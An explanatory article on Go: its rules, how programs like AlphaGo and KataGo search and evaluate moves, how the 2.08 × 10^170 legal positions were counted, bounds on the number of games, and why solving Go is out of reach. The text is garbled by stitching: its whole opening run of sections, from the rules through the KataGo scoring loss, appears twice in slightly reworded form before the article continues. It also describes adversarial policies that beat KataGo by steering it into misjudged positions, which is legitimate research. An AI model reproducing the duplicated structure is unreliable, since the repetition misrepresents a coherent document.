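# The size of Go, the programs that mastered it, and the strategies that beat them

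## What are the rules of Go, and how does a program choose a move?

Go is a two-player board game that originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. The players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to hold more of the board. The rules are short, but they allow about 2.08 × 10^170 arrangements of stones, far too many for any machine to examine.

For a long time the best Go programs played like good amateurs. Then Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that their program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board. Later programs became stronger than any human, among them KataGo, which anyone can download and run. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go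 AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that loses to amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, at settings where KataGo is stronger than any person. Explaining these results requires some details of the rules and of how a program chooses a move.

### Stones, liberties and capture

Black moves first, on an empty board. A move puts one stone on an empty intersection, called a point, and the stone stays there unless the opponent captures it. Stones of one colour that are adjacent along the lines, not diagonally, form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a group that loses its last liberty comes off the board.

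In this diagram X is a black stone, O is a white stone and a dot is an empty point:

```
5  . . . . .
4  . . X . .
3  . X O . .
2  . . X . .
1  . . . . .
   A B C D E
```

The white stone on C3 has one liberty left, at D3. Black can capture and remove the stone by playing there. If it is White's turn, White can play D3. The two white stones then form one group with three liberties, at D2, D4 and E3, and Black must fill all three to capture them.

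After placing a stone, a player removes any enemy groups without liberties before removing any of their own. A stone can therefore go on a completely surrounded point if it captures something, because the capture opens up a liberty. Most rule sets forbid suicide, a move that captures nothing and leaves the player's own stones without liberties.

That detail is the reason some groups are safe forever. Here is the bottom-left corner of a larger board:

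```
3  O O O O .
2  X X X X O
1  . X . X O
   A B C D E
```

The six black stones form one group. White has surrounded it, and its only liberties are A1 and C1. To capture it, White has to fill both, one stone at a time. But a white stone on A1 has no liberties and doesn't capture the group, because C1 is still open, so the white stone dies. The same thing happens if White starts at C1. Players call these enclosed empty points eyes, and a group with two eyes is alive, meaning White can't capture it unless Black fills in an eye. If Black plays C1, the group has seven stones and one eye, and White can capture all seven by playing A1.

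KataGo's published rules include a strict version of this idea. A group is "pass-alive" if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed every turn. The corner group above is pass-alive. A program can check this condition exactly, without predicting what either player will do.

Most groups in the middle of a game are far less settled than that, and whether they live depends on what both players do next. Two opposing groups may trap each other before either has two eyes. The players then race to fill each other's liberties, and normally the group with more liberties survives. In a standoff called seki, the two groups share their last liberties and whoever fills one first loses their own stones, so both groups stay on the board. Strong players work out such fights by reading ahead, sometimes dozens of moves.

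### Ko and superko

Because captured stones come off the board, a game could in principle repeat the same positions forever. Suppose Black captures a single white stone, and the capturing black stone has just one liberty, the point the white stone left. White could play there at once and capture the black stone, and the board would look exactly as it did before Black's move. Then Black could capture again, and so on.

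The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture. White must first play elsewhere, ideally making a threat that Black must answer, and can retake on the next turn because the rest of the board has changed. The broader superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position in the game.

With superko every game must end, since there are finitely many positions and no move may repeat an earlier one. But the legal moves now depend on the history of the game, so a program can't always determine them from the current board alone. In practice this rarely matters. Chinese tournaments normally use a simple ko rule, according to KataGo's rules page, even though the written Chinese rules appear to require superko.

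### Scoring, and the problem of dead stones

A player who sees no useful move can pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, the Chinese method, a player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that their stones alone surround. A game on the 9 by 9 board that beginners often use might finish with 44 points for Black, 36 for White and one that belongs to neither. Japanese and Korean players use territory scoring, which counts surrounded empty points and captured stones. The two methods almost always agree on the winner.

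Moving first is an advantage, so White gets a fixed bonus called komi. Wang and colleagues set it at 6.5 points, and the half point rules out a tie. With that komi, Black would still win the 9 by 9 game above, 44 to 42.5. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by a hundred. The weaker player can take Black and begin with several stones, called handicap stones, already on the board. To make the games harder for AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues gave some of its computer opponents four handicap stones.

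Human players rarely play a game out to the last capture. They stop when the outcome is clear, agree on which remaining stones are dead (meaning their owner could not save them), remove those stones and count the score. If they disagree, they play on or call a referee. This works well between people, but judging which stones are dead is the hardest thing in the game to get a computer to do reliably.

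Computer Go mostly relies on rules that avoid this judgement. In *The game of Go*, Tromp and Taylor state the rules in ten numbered statements, none of which mentions eyes or dead stones. Their key notion is that a point "reaches" a colour if a path of adjacent points, all in the same state as the starting point, leads from it to a point of that colour. A group has no liberties if it doesn't reach an empty point. A player's score is the number of points of their colour, plus the empty points that reach only that colour. Tromp and Taylor allow suicide, but Go programmers often use a version without it, according to *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a set of notes from the University of Alberta.

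Under these rules the board counts exactly as it stands after the second pass, and that can make an enormous difference. Say Black has walled off a region of 20 points, and inside it sits one hopeless white stone. Two club players would remove the stone and give Black 20 points. Under Tromp–Taylor scoring White gets one point for the stone, and Black gets nothing for the 19 empty points if they are all connected, because they reach a white stone as well as black ones. Black can easily prevent this by playing on and capturing the stone. Under area scoring that costs nothing, since a stone placed in one's own territory is worth the same point as the empty spot it fills. But Black does have to do it before passing. (Tromp and Taylor offer removal by agreement as an optional shortcut for human players.)

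KataGo has lost games this way. In one example from Wang and colleagues, KataGo, playing without search, passed while its opponent's stray stones were still in its territory in the top left of the board. The opponent also passed, which ended the game. KataGo's territory didn't count because of those stray stones, while the opponent's corner counted in full because it had no KataGo stones in it.

Many Go players would call that a technicality, and by human custom it is. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules and was set to follow them, with its options for human-style passing switched off. They also softened the scoring slightly by first removing enemy stones inside areas that were already pass-alive. Their reply seems right to me, but only partly sufficient, because KataGo trained on many rule sets. Its developer put the share of games under this one at a few percent,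 or perhaps 10 to 20% if one ignores small differences over ko and suicide. The more famous attack on KataGo captures a large group outright, so it doesn't depend on scoring.

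## What are the rules of Go, and how does a program choose a move?

Go is a two-player board game that originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. The players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to hold more of the board than the other. The rules are short, but they allow about 2.08 × 10^170 arrangements of stones, far too many for any machine to examine.

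For a long time the best Go programs played at the level of good amateurs. Then Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, reported that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board. Later programs became stronger than any human, among them KataGo, which anyone can download and run. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that loses to amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, at settings where KataGo is stronger than any person. Understanding how this is possible requires some details of the rules and of how a program chooses a move.

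### Stones, liberties and capture

Black moves first, on an empty board. A move puts one stone on an empty intersection, called a point, and the stone stays there unless captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group (diagonal neighbours don't count). The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a group that loses its last liberty is captured and comes off the board.

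In this diagram X is a black stone, O is a white stone and a dot is an empty point:

```
5  . . . . .
4  . . X . .
3  . X O . .
2  . . X . .
1  . . . . .
   A B C D E
```

The white stone on C3 has one liberty left, at D3. If Black plays there, Black captures the stone and removes it. If it is White's turn, White can play D3. The two white stones then make one group with three liberties, at D2, D4 and E3, and Black must fill all three to capture it.

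After placing a stone, a player first removes any enemy groups without liberties, and only then any of their own. So a stone can go on a completely surrounded point if it captures something there, because the capture opens up a liberty. A move that captures nothing and would kill the player's own stones is called suicide, and most rule sets forbid it.

That detail is the reason some groups are safe forever. Here is the bottom-left corner of a larger board:

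```
3  O O O O .
2  X X X X O
1  . X . X O
   A B C D E
```

The six black stones form one group. White has surrounded it, and its only liberties are A1 and C1. To capture it, White has to fill both, one stone at a time. But a white stone on A1 has no liberties and doesn't take Black's last one, since C1 is still open, so the white stone dies. The same thing happens if White starts at C1. Players call these enclosed empty points eyes. A group with two eyes is alive, which means White can never capture it unless Black fills in an eye. If Black plays C1, the group has seven stones and one eye, and White captures all seven by playing A1.

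KataGo's published rules include a strict version of this idea. A group is "pass-alive" if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed every turn. The corner group above is pass-alive. A program can check this condition exactly, without estimating what the players are likely to do.

Most groups in the middle of a game are far less settled. Two opposing groups may trap each other before either has two eyes. The players then race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more liberties normally survives. In a standoff called seki, the two groups share their last liberties and whoever fills one first loses their own stones, so both groups stay on the board. Strong players work out such fights by reading ahead, sometimes dozens of moves.

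### Ko and superko

Because captured stones come off the board, a game could in principle repeat the same positions forever. If Black captures a single white stone, and the capturing stone's only liberty is the point the white stone vacated, White could immediately play there and capture it. The board would then look exactly as it did before Black's move, so Black could capture again, and so on.

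The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture. White must first play elsewhere, ideally with a threat that Black must answer, and can retake on the following turn because the rest of the board has changed. The broader superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the game.

With superko, every game must end, because there are finitely many positions and no move may repeat an earlier one. But the legal moves then depend on the game's history, so a program cannot always tell which moves are legal from the current board alone. This rarely matters in practice. Chinese tournaments normally use a simple ko rule, according to KataGo's rules page, even though the written Chinese rules appear to require superko.

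### Scoring, and the problem of dead stones

A player who sees no useful move can pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, the Chinese method, a player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that their stones alone surround. A game on the 9 by 9 board that beginners often use might finish with 44 points for Black, 36 for White and one point that belongs to neither player. Japanese and Korean players use territory scoring, which counts surrounded empty points and captured stones. The two methods almost always produce the same winner.

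Moving first is an advantage, so White gets a fixed bonus called komi. Wang and colleagues set it at 6.5 points, and the half point rules out a tie. With that komi, Black would still win the 9 by 9 game above, 44 to 42.5. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by a hundred. When the players are unequal, the weaker one can take Black and start with several handicap stones already on the board. Silver and colleagues gave some of AlphaGo's computer opponents four handicap stones to make the games harder for AlphaGo.

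Human players rarely play a game out to the last capture. They stop when the outcome is clear, agree on which remaining stones are dead (their owner could not save them), remove those stones and count the score. If they disagree, they play on or call a referee. This works well between people, but their judgement of which stones are dead is hard to write down as an exact rule.

Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* avoids the judgement by reducing the rules to ten statements, none of which mentions eyes or dead stones. In these rules, a point "reaches" a colour if a path of adjacent points, all in the same state as the starting point, leads from it to a point of that colour. A player's score is the number of points of their colour, plus the empty points that reach only that colour. The rules allow suicide, but Go programmers often use a version that doesn't, according to *Tromp-Taylor go rules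 explained*, a set of notes from the University of Alberta.

Under these rules the board counts exactly as it stands after the second pass, and that can make an enormous difference. Say Black has walled off a region of 20 points, and inside it sits one hopeless white stone. Two club players would remove the stone and give Black 20 points. Under Tromp–Taylor scoring White gets one point for the stone, and Black gets nothing for the 19 empty points if they are all connected, because they reach a white stone as well as black ones. Black can prevent this by playing on and capturing the stone. Under area scoring that costs nothing, since a stone placed in one's own territory is worth the same point as the empty spot it fills. But Black does have to do it before the game ends. (Tromp and Taylor offer removal by agreement as an optional shortcut.)

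KataGo has lost games this way. In one that Wang and colleagues show, KataGo, playing without any search, passed while its opponent's stray stones were still in its territory in the top left of the board. The opponent passed too, which ended the game. Because of those stones, KataGo's territory in the top left counted for nothing, while the opponent's corner, which had no KataGo stones in it, counted in full.

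By human custom that is a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules and that they had set it to follow them, with its options for human-style passing switched off. They also made the scoring slightly more lenient by first removing enemy stones inside pass-alive areas. The reply is fair, but KataGo trained on many rule sets, and its developer estimated that this one accounted for a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20% if one ignores small differences over ko and suicide. The attack that gave the 97% figure doesn't depend on this quirk of scoring, because it captures a large group outright.

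### Looking ahead

Take any position, draw a branch for each legal move, then a branch for each reply, and carry on until every line of play has ended. The result is a game tree. With the whole tree in hand, finding the best move would be bookkeeping. The rules give the result of each finished game, and from there one works backwards:

- If the game is over, the value of the position is the result.
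- If Black is to move, the value is the highest among the positions Black can move to.
- If White is to move, the value is the lowest among the positions White can move to.

This procedure is called minimax, because one player maximises the number that the other minimises. Suppose Black has two moves. After the first, White's replies leave Black either 5 points ahead or 3 points behind. After the second, they leave Black ahead by 1 or by 2. The first move could lead to Black's best outcome, but White would choose the reply that leaves Black 3 points behind, so that move is worth −3. The second is worth +1, so Black should play it.

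In *Lecture 22*, from a course at the University of Toronto, Grosse and Ba trace the idea of solving games this way to Claude Shannon in 1949. The method works in principle for any game with finitely many states. But a Go player has around 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts around 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess, so the tree is too large for anyone to draw.

A program usually looks only a limited number of moves ahead and then applies an evaluation function, a formula or procedure that estimates how good a position is without playing it out. It then runs minimax on these estimates as if they were the results of finished games. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined carefully hand-designed features of the position into a score. This approach suits chess because adding up the values of the pieces is already a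 good guide to who is winning. In Go, the stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will live, which may depend on a fight that won't be settled for another 30 moves. Silver and colleagues recall that before AlphaGo, people believed a good evaluation function for Go was out of reach.

A bad estimate can make the program choose a losing move. In the example of Black's two moves, if the evaluation function scores the −3 position as +4, the first move appears to guarantee at least 4 points. The program plays it, and White wins by choosing the reply that leads to the −3 position. White doesn't have to be good at Go in general, but only has to know one kind of position that the program scores incorrectly and be able to steer the game there.

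### Learned judgement

AlphaGo and its successors use a neural network as their evaluation function. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, arranged in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear step. To train the network, a computer feeds it examples with known answers, measures the error in its outputs, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many times. Whatever the network learns about what an eye is, or why a group with few liberties is in trouble, comes from these examples and not from rules written by a programmer.

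Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo's networks the board as a 19 by 19 grid, much as one would give a picture to an image-recognition network. A value network returns one number, an estimate of who will win, so the program can stop searching a line of play before the game ends. A policy network returns a probability for each legal move, which lets the program ignore most of them. A tree search uses both networks to pick the move.

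### Measuring strength

Go researchers compare programs on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Only differences between ratings mean anything. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the chance that A wins (leaving draws aside) is

`P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))`

If the players have equal ratings, A should win half the games. If A leads by 230 points, the exponent is −230/400 = −0.575, and 10^−0.575 is about 0.266, so A should win 1/1.266 of the games, or 79%. According to Silver and colleagues, that gap is roughly one amateur dan on the online server KGS, which is one step in rank among strong amateurs.

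The formula treats strength as one number, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Wang and colleagues' program doesn't fit this assumption. Its 97% win rate against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, which is itself far above the best professionals, and the amateurs who beat Wang and colleagues' program would need even higher ratings.

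## How many positions and games are there, and how were they counted?

A point can be empty, black or white, so the 361 points of the standard board allow 3^361 colourings, about 1.74 × 10^172. Most of these contain a group with no liberties, so they can't occur in a game. The rest are called legal positions.

Every legal position can also occur in some game, though not necessarily a sensible one. Removing stones one by one from a legal position never leaves a group without a liberty, because each vacated point becomes a liberty for the stones next to it. Two players could therefore build the position without captures by placing the same stones in reverse order, with a pass whenever one colour has to play twice in a row. Checking the liberties is thus enough to decide whether a position is legal.

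### From 2 by 2 to 19 by 19

On a 2 by 2 board there are 3^4 = 81 colourings. Sixteen of them fill all four points and so leave no liberties at all. With three stones on the board, only the stone diagonally opposite the empty point can be in trouble:

```
2  O X
1  . O
   A B
```

Both white stones touch the empty point at A1. The black stone at B2 touches only white stones, so it has no liberty and the position is illegal. The same is true of a white stone at B2 with two black neighbours. The empty point can be any of the four points, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 illegal positions of this kind. With two stones or fewer, every group touches an empty point. That leaves 81 − 16 − 8 = 57 legal positions.

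The legal share shrinks as the board grows:

| Board | Legal positions | Share of all colourings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 57 | 70.4% |
| 5 × 5 | 414,295,148,741 | 48.9% |
| 9 × 9 | 1.04 × 10^38 | 23.4% |
| 13 × 13 | 3.72 × 10^79 | 8.7% |
| 19 × 19 | 2.08 × 10^170 | 1.2% |

The last figure surprised some Go programmers, but a rough calculation gets close to it. In a random colouring, a point in the middle of the board holds a stone whose four neighbours are all enemy stones with probability 2/3^5, or 2/243. The probability is 2/81 on the edge, where a point has three neighbours, and 2/27 in a corner, where it has two. Adding these up over all 361 points gives an average of about 4.35 captured single stones per colouring. If the captures were independent, the chance of having none would be e^−4.35, or about 1.3%. This is close to the true 1.2%, even though the calculation ignores larger captured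 groups and the overlaps between neighbouring points.

People had good estimates long before they had the exact number. Shen Kuo, an 11th-century Chinese scholar, put the number of board positions at around 10^172, which is close to the number of all possible arrangements of stones, legal or not. In 1992 Achim Flammenkamp posted a much better estimate to a newsgroup. He had generated random arrangements by computer and found that about 1.2% were legal, which gave 2.089 × 10^170.

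The exact count came in January 2016. Tromp (2016), in *The Number of Legal Go Positions*, gives all 171 digits:

```
2081681993819799846
9947863334486277028
6522453884530548425
6394568209274196127
3801537852564845169
8519643907259916015
6281285460898883144
2712971531931755773
6620397247064840935
```

This count treats rotations, mirror images and colour-swapped versions of a position as different positions. Dividing it by 16 counts them as one and still leaves about 1.3 × 10^169. Tromp (2016) explains in *Number of Go positions computed at last* that the result is correct in roughly the first 85 digits.

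### Counting without listing

The obvious way to count is to generate every colouring and test it. In 1994 several programmers did this, and the largest count they published was for a 4 by 5 board, with 1,840,058,693 legal positions. A week of computing would have settled 5 by 5. But 6 by 6 would have taken over 10,000 times longer, according to Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, who worked out the theory of a far better method. (They credit a newsgroup post by Les Fables in January 2000 with the first detailed explanation of it.)

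The method fills the board one point at a time and remembers only what could still matter. It is easiest to follow on a board with a single row. Going from left to right, everything about the filled part that can affect the rest is in its last point, which is in one of three conditions:

- It is empty.
- It holds a stone whose group already has a liberty.
- It holds a stone whose group still needs one.

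The program then adds a point. The point can always be left empty, which gives a liberty to any neighbouring group without one. A stone of either colour next to an empty point has a liberty. A stone next to one of its own colour joins that stone's group and shares its liberties. A stone next to an enemy stone starts a new group with no liberty yet, provided the enemy group already has one. If the enemy group has none, it can no longer get one, so the program discards that case.

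These rules turn each line of the following table into the next:

| Points filled | Last point empty | Last stone has a liberty | Last stone needs a liberty | Legal positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 19 | 22 | 12 | 41 |
| 5 | 53 | 60 | 34 | 113 |

For example, a row of four points has 7 + 8 + 4 = 19 cases that end in an empty point, 2 × 7 + 8 = 22 that end in a stone with a liberty, and 8 + 4 = 12 that end in a stone that still needs one. If the board stops there, the 12 are illegal, which leaves 41 legal positions. The count uses three running totals instead of a list of all 81 colourings, and a longer row would also need only three.

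A full board needs more bookkeeping, because the filled part meets the unfilled part along a whole line of points. Below are the top two rows of two boards, each four points wide, with question marks for points that are still to come:

```
. X X O        X . X X
X X O O        X X O O
? ? ? ?        ? ? ? ?
```

The top rows differ, but in both boards the second row is black, black, white, white. The black stones have a liberty above, and the two white stones form a group that needs one from below. Any way of filling the remaining rows that makes the left board legal also makes the right one legal, so the program can merge the two into one entry with a count of 2.

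Tromp and Farnebäck call the information in such an entry a border state. It records the colour of the most recently filled point in each column, which stones have liberties, and which stones without liberties are connected. The connections matter because two black stones at opposite ends of the border may belong to one group that joins up further back, in which case one liberty would save both.

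The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Start with an empty list of points and a single entry with the number 1.
2. For each entry, try the next point empty, black and white. Discard any case in which a group without liberties has lost contact with the border.
3. Give each surviving case the number of the entry it came from.
4. If several cases have the same border state, add their numbers together and keep one entry.
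5. After the last point, add up the numbers of all entries in which no group still needs a liberty.

The number of border states grows about fivefold with each extra line on the board, but the number of colourings grows far faster. Going from 18 by 18 to 19 by 19 adds 37 points, which multiplies the number of colourings by 3^37, or about 4.5 × 10^17.

### Why it took until 2016

A board 19 points wide has up to 363 billion border states, after merging those that differ only by swapping the colours. The program has to go through a list of roughly that size 361 times. The list doesn't fit in memory, so the program processes it in batches, sorting each one, merging equal states and writing the result to disk. The next pass merges the files.

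The final number takes up 566 bits, and storing hundreds of billions of numbers of that size would have made the disk problem much worse. Michal Koucký, who had helped with the boards from 14 by 14 to 17 by 17, suggested storing only remainders. Tromp therefore ran the count nine times, each time with a different divisor just below 2^64, and stored the remainder of each number, which fits into 64 bits. The full number can then be calculated from the nine final remainders using the Chinese remainder theorem, provided that no two divisors share a factor.

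The count for the 2 by 2 board shows how this works. Suppose one run finds that the count leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, and another finds that it leaves remainder 2 when divided by 11. The numbers below 7 × 11 = 77 that leave remainder 2 when divided by 11 are 2, 13, 24, 35, 46, 57 and 68. Only 57 also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, so the count must be 57.

The trick also exposes mistakes. If a faulty memory chip had turned the remainder 1 into a 2, the answer would have come out as 2 instead of 57. On the full board a small error in one run would throw the combined result off just as badly. Tromp could check for that because he and Farnebäck had a very accurate approximation:

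`L(m, n) ≈ 0.8506 × 0.96554^(m+n) × 2.975734^(mn)`

Here L(m, n) is the number of legal positions on an m by n board. Each additional point multiplies the count by slightly less than 3, and the middle factor corrects for the edges. With more decimals in the constants, the formula is already accurate to within 0.01% on a 5 by 5 board. The form of the formula rests on a conjecture that Tromp and Farnebäck did not prove, but it agrees closely with every exact count they had.

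Tromp spent ten years asking universities and companies for machines to run the 19 by 19 computation. It ran from 9 March to 26 December 2015 on clusters at two research institutes in Princeton and on a commercial cloud server. It used over 250,000 processor-hours, or more than 28 years on a single processor, and moved about 30 petabytes to and from disk. *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go* (Shotwell, 2016) recommends a server with 15 terabytes of fast disk space, and allowing a few months, to repeat one of the nine runs.

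The exact count confirmed the first ten digits, which the approximation had given by 2006. When asked on the mailing list what players or programmers could learn from the result, Tromp said they could learn nothing from it, and that it gave no clue to how hard Go would be to solve.

### Go beside chess and checkers

Chess has no test of legality as simple as counting liberties. To decide whether a chess position can arise, one may have to work backwards through the moves that could have led to it, and composers make difficult puzzles out of exactly this. Tromp and Farnebäck therefore give only an upper bound for chess. The table compares the games by number of positions:

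| Game | Squares or points in use | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 42 | 4.5 × 10^12 |
| Checkers (8 × 8) | 32 | about 5 × 10^20 |
| Chess | 64 | at most 4.5 × 10^46 |
| Go (9 × 9) | 81 | 1.04 × 10^38 |
| Go (19 × 19) | 361 | 2.08 × 10^170 |

The checkers figure, like the chess one, includes arrangements that no game can reach. Much of the gap between chess and Go comes from Go's larger board. Go on a 9 by 9 board has fewer positions than the upper bound for chess, and Go on a 10 by 10 board has about twice as many as that bound.

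### From positions to games

A game is a sequence of moves, and many sequences can lead to the same position. If 50 black and 50 white stones are on the board and nobody has captured anything, each player could have placed their stones in any order. That makes 50! × 50!, or about 10^129, possible sequences leading to that position.

The usual estimate of the size of Go's game tree goes back to the computer scientist Victor Allis in 1994. Assuming 250 choices at each of 150 moves gives 250^150, or about 10^360. The same calculation for chess, with 35 choices and 80 moves, gives roughly 10^123.

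These estimates are for typical games and depend heavily on what counts as typical. Walraet (2016), in *A Googolplex of Go Games*, mentions another common figure, 10^800, which assumes up to 400 moves with an average of 100 choices per move. These figures are not the number of games the rules allow. Jasiek (2016), in *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism*, stresses that this number is unknown and that mathematicians have only bounds for it.

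On tiny boards one can count the games exactly. A board of two points has five legal positions, the empty board and four with one stone of either colour on either point. Under superko, which forbids repeating an earlier position, nine games are possible. In one, both players pass immediately. In four, one player places a stone and then both pass. In the other four, the opponent captures that stone by playing on the other point, after which any further move would recreate an earlier position.

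The 2 by 2 board has only 57 positions but allows 386,356,909,593 games. Without capture, a game would end after at most one stone per point, but captures free points for new stones, so players can refill the board repeatedly as long as they never recreate an earlier position.

Tromp and Farnebäck used this to construct extremely long games on the full board. They set aside 103 connected points for Black and another 103 for White, so that each of the other 155 points touches both areas. Once Black has filled the black area and some of the shared points, Black passes while White fills the white area and then the rest of the shared points. White's last stone takes Black's last liberty and captures every black stone. Then Black does the same to White.

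The players can keep doing this because each time they leave a new one of the 2^155 possible patterns on the 155 shared points. The game lasts for more than 10^48 moves. The player who rebuilds can fill their 103 points in any order, so there are 103! possible orders on each of 2^154 occasions. The rules therefore allow at least (103!)^(2^154) games, which is more than 10^(10^48).

Walraet found a way to make the games much longer. The players use each pattern of stones in one half of the board only once. While a pattern stands, they can fill and clear the second half without repeating any earlier position, just as an odometer's fast wheels can run through all their digits again each time a slower wheel moves. By itself this gives games of about 10^51 moves. Using the same scheme inside the second half, and again inside its corners, brings the length to over 10^68 moves. When Walraet used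 every legal pattern of both colours, instead of only patterns of one colour, the bound rose to 9.6 × 10^104 moves.

*A Googolplex of Go Games* (Walraet and Tromp, 2016) gives a lower bound of 10^(10^100) on the number of possible Go games. This number, a googolplex, is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

The number of games is at most 361 to the power of 2.08 × 10^170, which is less than 10^(10^171). This upper bound holds because under superko a game passes through each legal position at most once, and Tromp and Farnebäck show that the average number of next positions is below 361. The true number must be smaller, since they also prove that no game on a board with at least two rows and two columns can visit every legal position. The true number has more than 10^100 digits, too many to ever write out in full.

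## Could Go be solved by examining every position?

To solve a game is to prove how it ends when neither player makes a mistake. For Go, a proof wouldn't have to cover all 2.08 × 10^170 positions, but every known method would still have to examine far more of them than any computer could. Van der Werf and Winands (2009), in *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*, use three definitions that go back to Victor Allis:

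- An ultra-weak solution proves the result from the starting position, but need not show how to achieve it.
- A weak solution also gives a strategy that achieves at least this result from the start of the game, whatever the opponent does.
- A strong solution gives such a strategy for every legal position.

Connect Four has a strong solution. Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, has an ultra-weak one. John Nash proved that the first player can always win on a board of any size, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards.

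A similar argument gives part of an ultra-weak solution for Go without komi. Suppose White had a strategy that always won. Black could pass on the first move, and if White also passed, the game would end in a tie on an empty board. If White placed a stone instead, Black would be the second player and could use White's winning strategy. The players can't both win, so White has no such strategy and Black can at least tie. With komi the argument fails, because White keeps the bonus points when Black copies the strategy.

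### One good move is enough

A proof that Black wins must cover every move White could make, but only one good move for Black in each position. Suppose there are always 10 legal moves and the game lasts four moves, two by each player. The full game tree ends in 10^4 = 10,000 positions, while a winning strategy for Black leads to only 10^2 = 100 of them. With b legal moves in each position and a game of d moves, the number of final positions to check falls from b^d to roughly b^(d/2).

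A program doesn't know the good moves in advance, but alpha–beta pruning lets it reject many bad ones without checking every reply. Suppose it has found that one of Black's moves guarantees a lead of 1 point. If it then finds a White reply to another move that leaves Black 3 points behind, it can drop that move without checking White's other replies, since they can't make the move any better for Black. If the program had started with the bad move, it would have had to check every reply to both. The full saving, which cuts the search to about b^(d/2) positions, therefore requires trying the best moves first.

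*Expected Work Search* (Randall, Müller and colleagues, 2024) decides which move to try first by dividing the work each move is expected to need by the estimated chance that it wins. A move expected to need 100 units of work, with a 50% chance of winning, scores 200. One expected to need 30 units, with a 10% chance, scores 300. The program tries the move with the lower score first, even though that move is expected to take more work. A bad estimate can slow the search but can't make the proof wrong, because the program only accepts a win that it has traced to a definite result.

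Checkers shows how much a solver can skip in practice. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play leads to a draw, completing a project begun in 1989. They worked backwards from positions with a single piece to calculate the result of all 3.9 × 10^13 positions with ten pieces or fewer. They then searched forward from the opening, following only the lines the proof needed, until these reached positions with known results.

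The forward search examined about 10^14 positions. Even with the endgame database added, that is less than one in three million of the 5 × 10^20 positions in checkers. The proof needed only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves. It also helped that checkers players must capture when they can, which soon brings the game down to ten pieces. Go has no such rule, and its board mostly fills up as the game goes on.

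### What physics allows

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated how many elementary operations all the matter in the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Leaving out small factors, Lloyd's estimate is

`operations ≈ ρ × c^5 × t^4 / ħ ≈ 10^120`

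Here ρ is the average density of matter, c is the speed of light and t is the age of the universe. The energy of the matter is about ρc^2 times the volume c^3t^3. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total. The same matter could store about 10^90 bits.

Even at one operation per position, examining all 10^170 Go positions would take 10^50 times as many operations as the universe has had time to perform.

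Now suppose, optimistically, that a weak solution needed only the square root of the number of positions, about 10^85. That is well within Lloyd's limit, so the obstacle becomes energy. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, which depends on the temperature T of the surroundings. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation that fills space, the minimum is

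`k_B × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 2.7 × 0.693 ≈ 2.6 × 10^-23 joules`

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing one bit for each of 10^85 positions would take 2.6 × 10^62 joules. If the Galaxy has the mass of 10^12 Suns, a common round figure that includes dark matter, converting all of it into energy would yield about 1.8 × 10^59 joules. The search would use up some 1,400 such galaxies.

This does not make a solution physically impossible, because Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a reversible computer, whose every step can be undone, could in principle avoid it. Lloyd gives the example of flipping a bit stored in the spin of an atomic nucleus, which requires energy but need not turn any of it into heat. Nobody has built a reversible computer anywhere near the necessary scale.

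Taking the square root of the number of positions is only a rule of thumb, and no theorem guarantees that saving. The alpha–beta saving applies to the game tree, and the square root of 10^360 is 10^180, which is more than the number of positions. A program that stores its result for each position needs to examine each one only once, at least when the game's history doesn't matter.

The rule that solving a game requires examining about the square root of its number of positions is too optimistic where it can be checked. Solving checkers required examining about 6,000 times the square root. For Go on a 5 by 5 board, van der Werf and Winands needed 603 million steps, over 900 times the square root. On a 5 by 6 board, they needed 214 billion steps for just one half of the proof, more than 20,000 times the square root. Their counts include repeat visits to the same position. But someone might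 find a clever argument that avoids most of the search, as Nash did for Hex.

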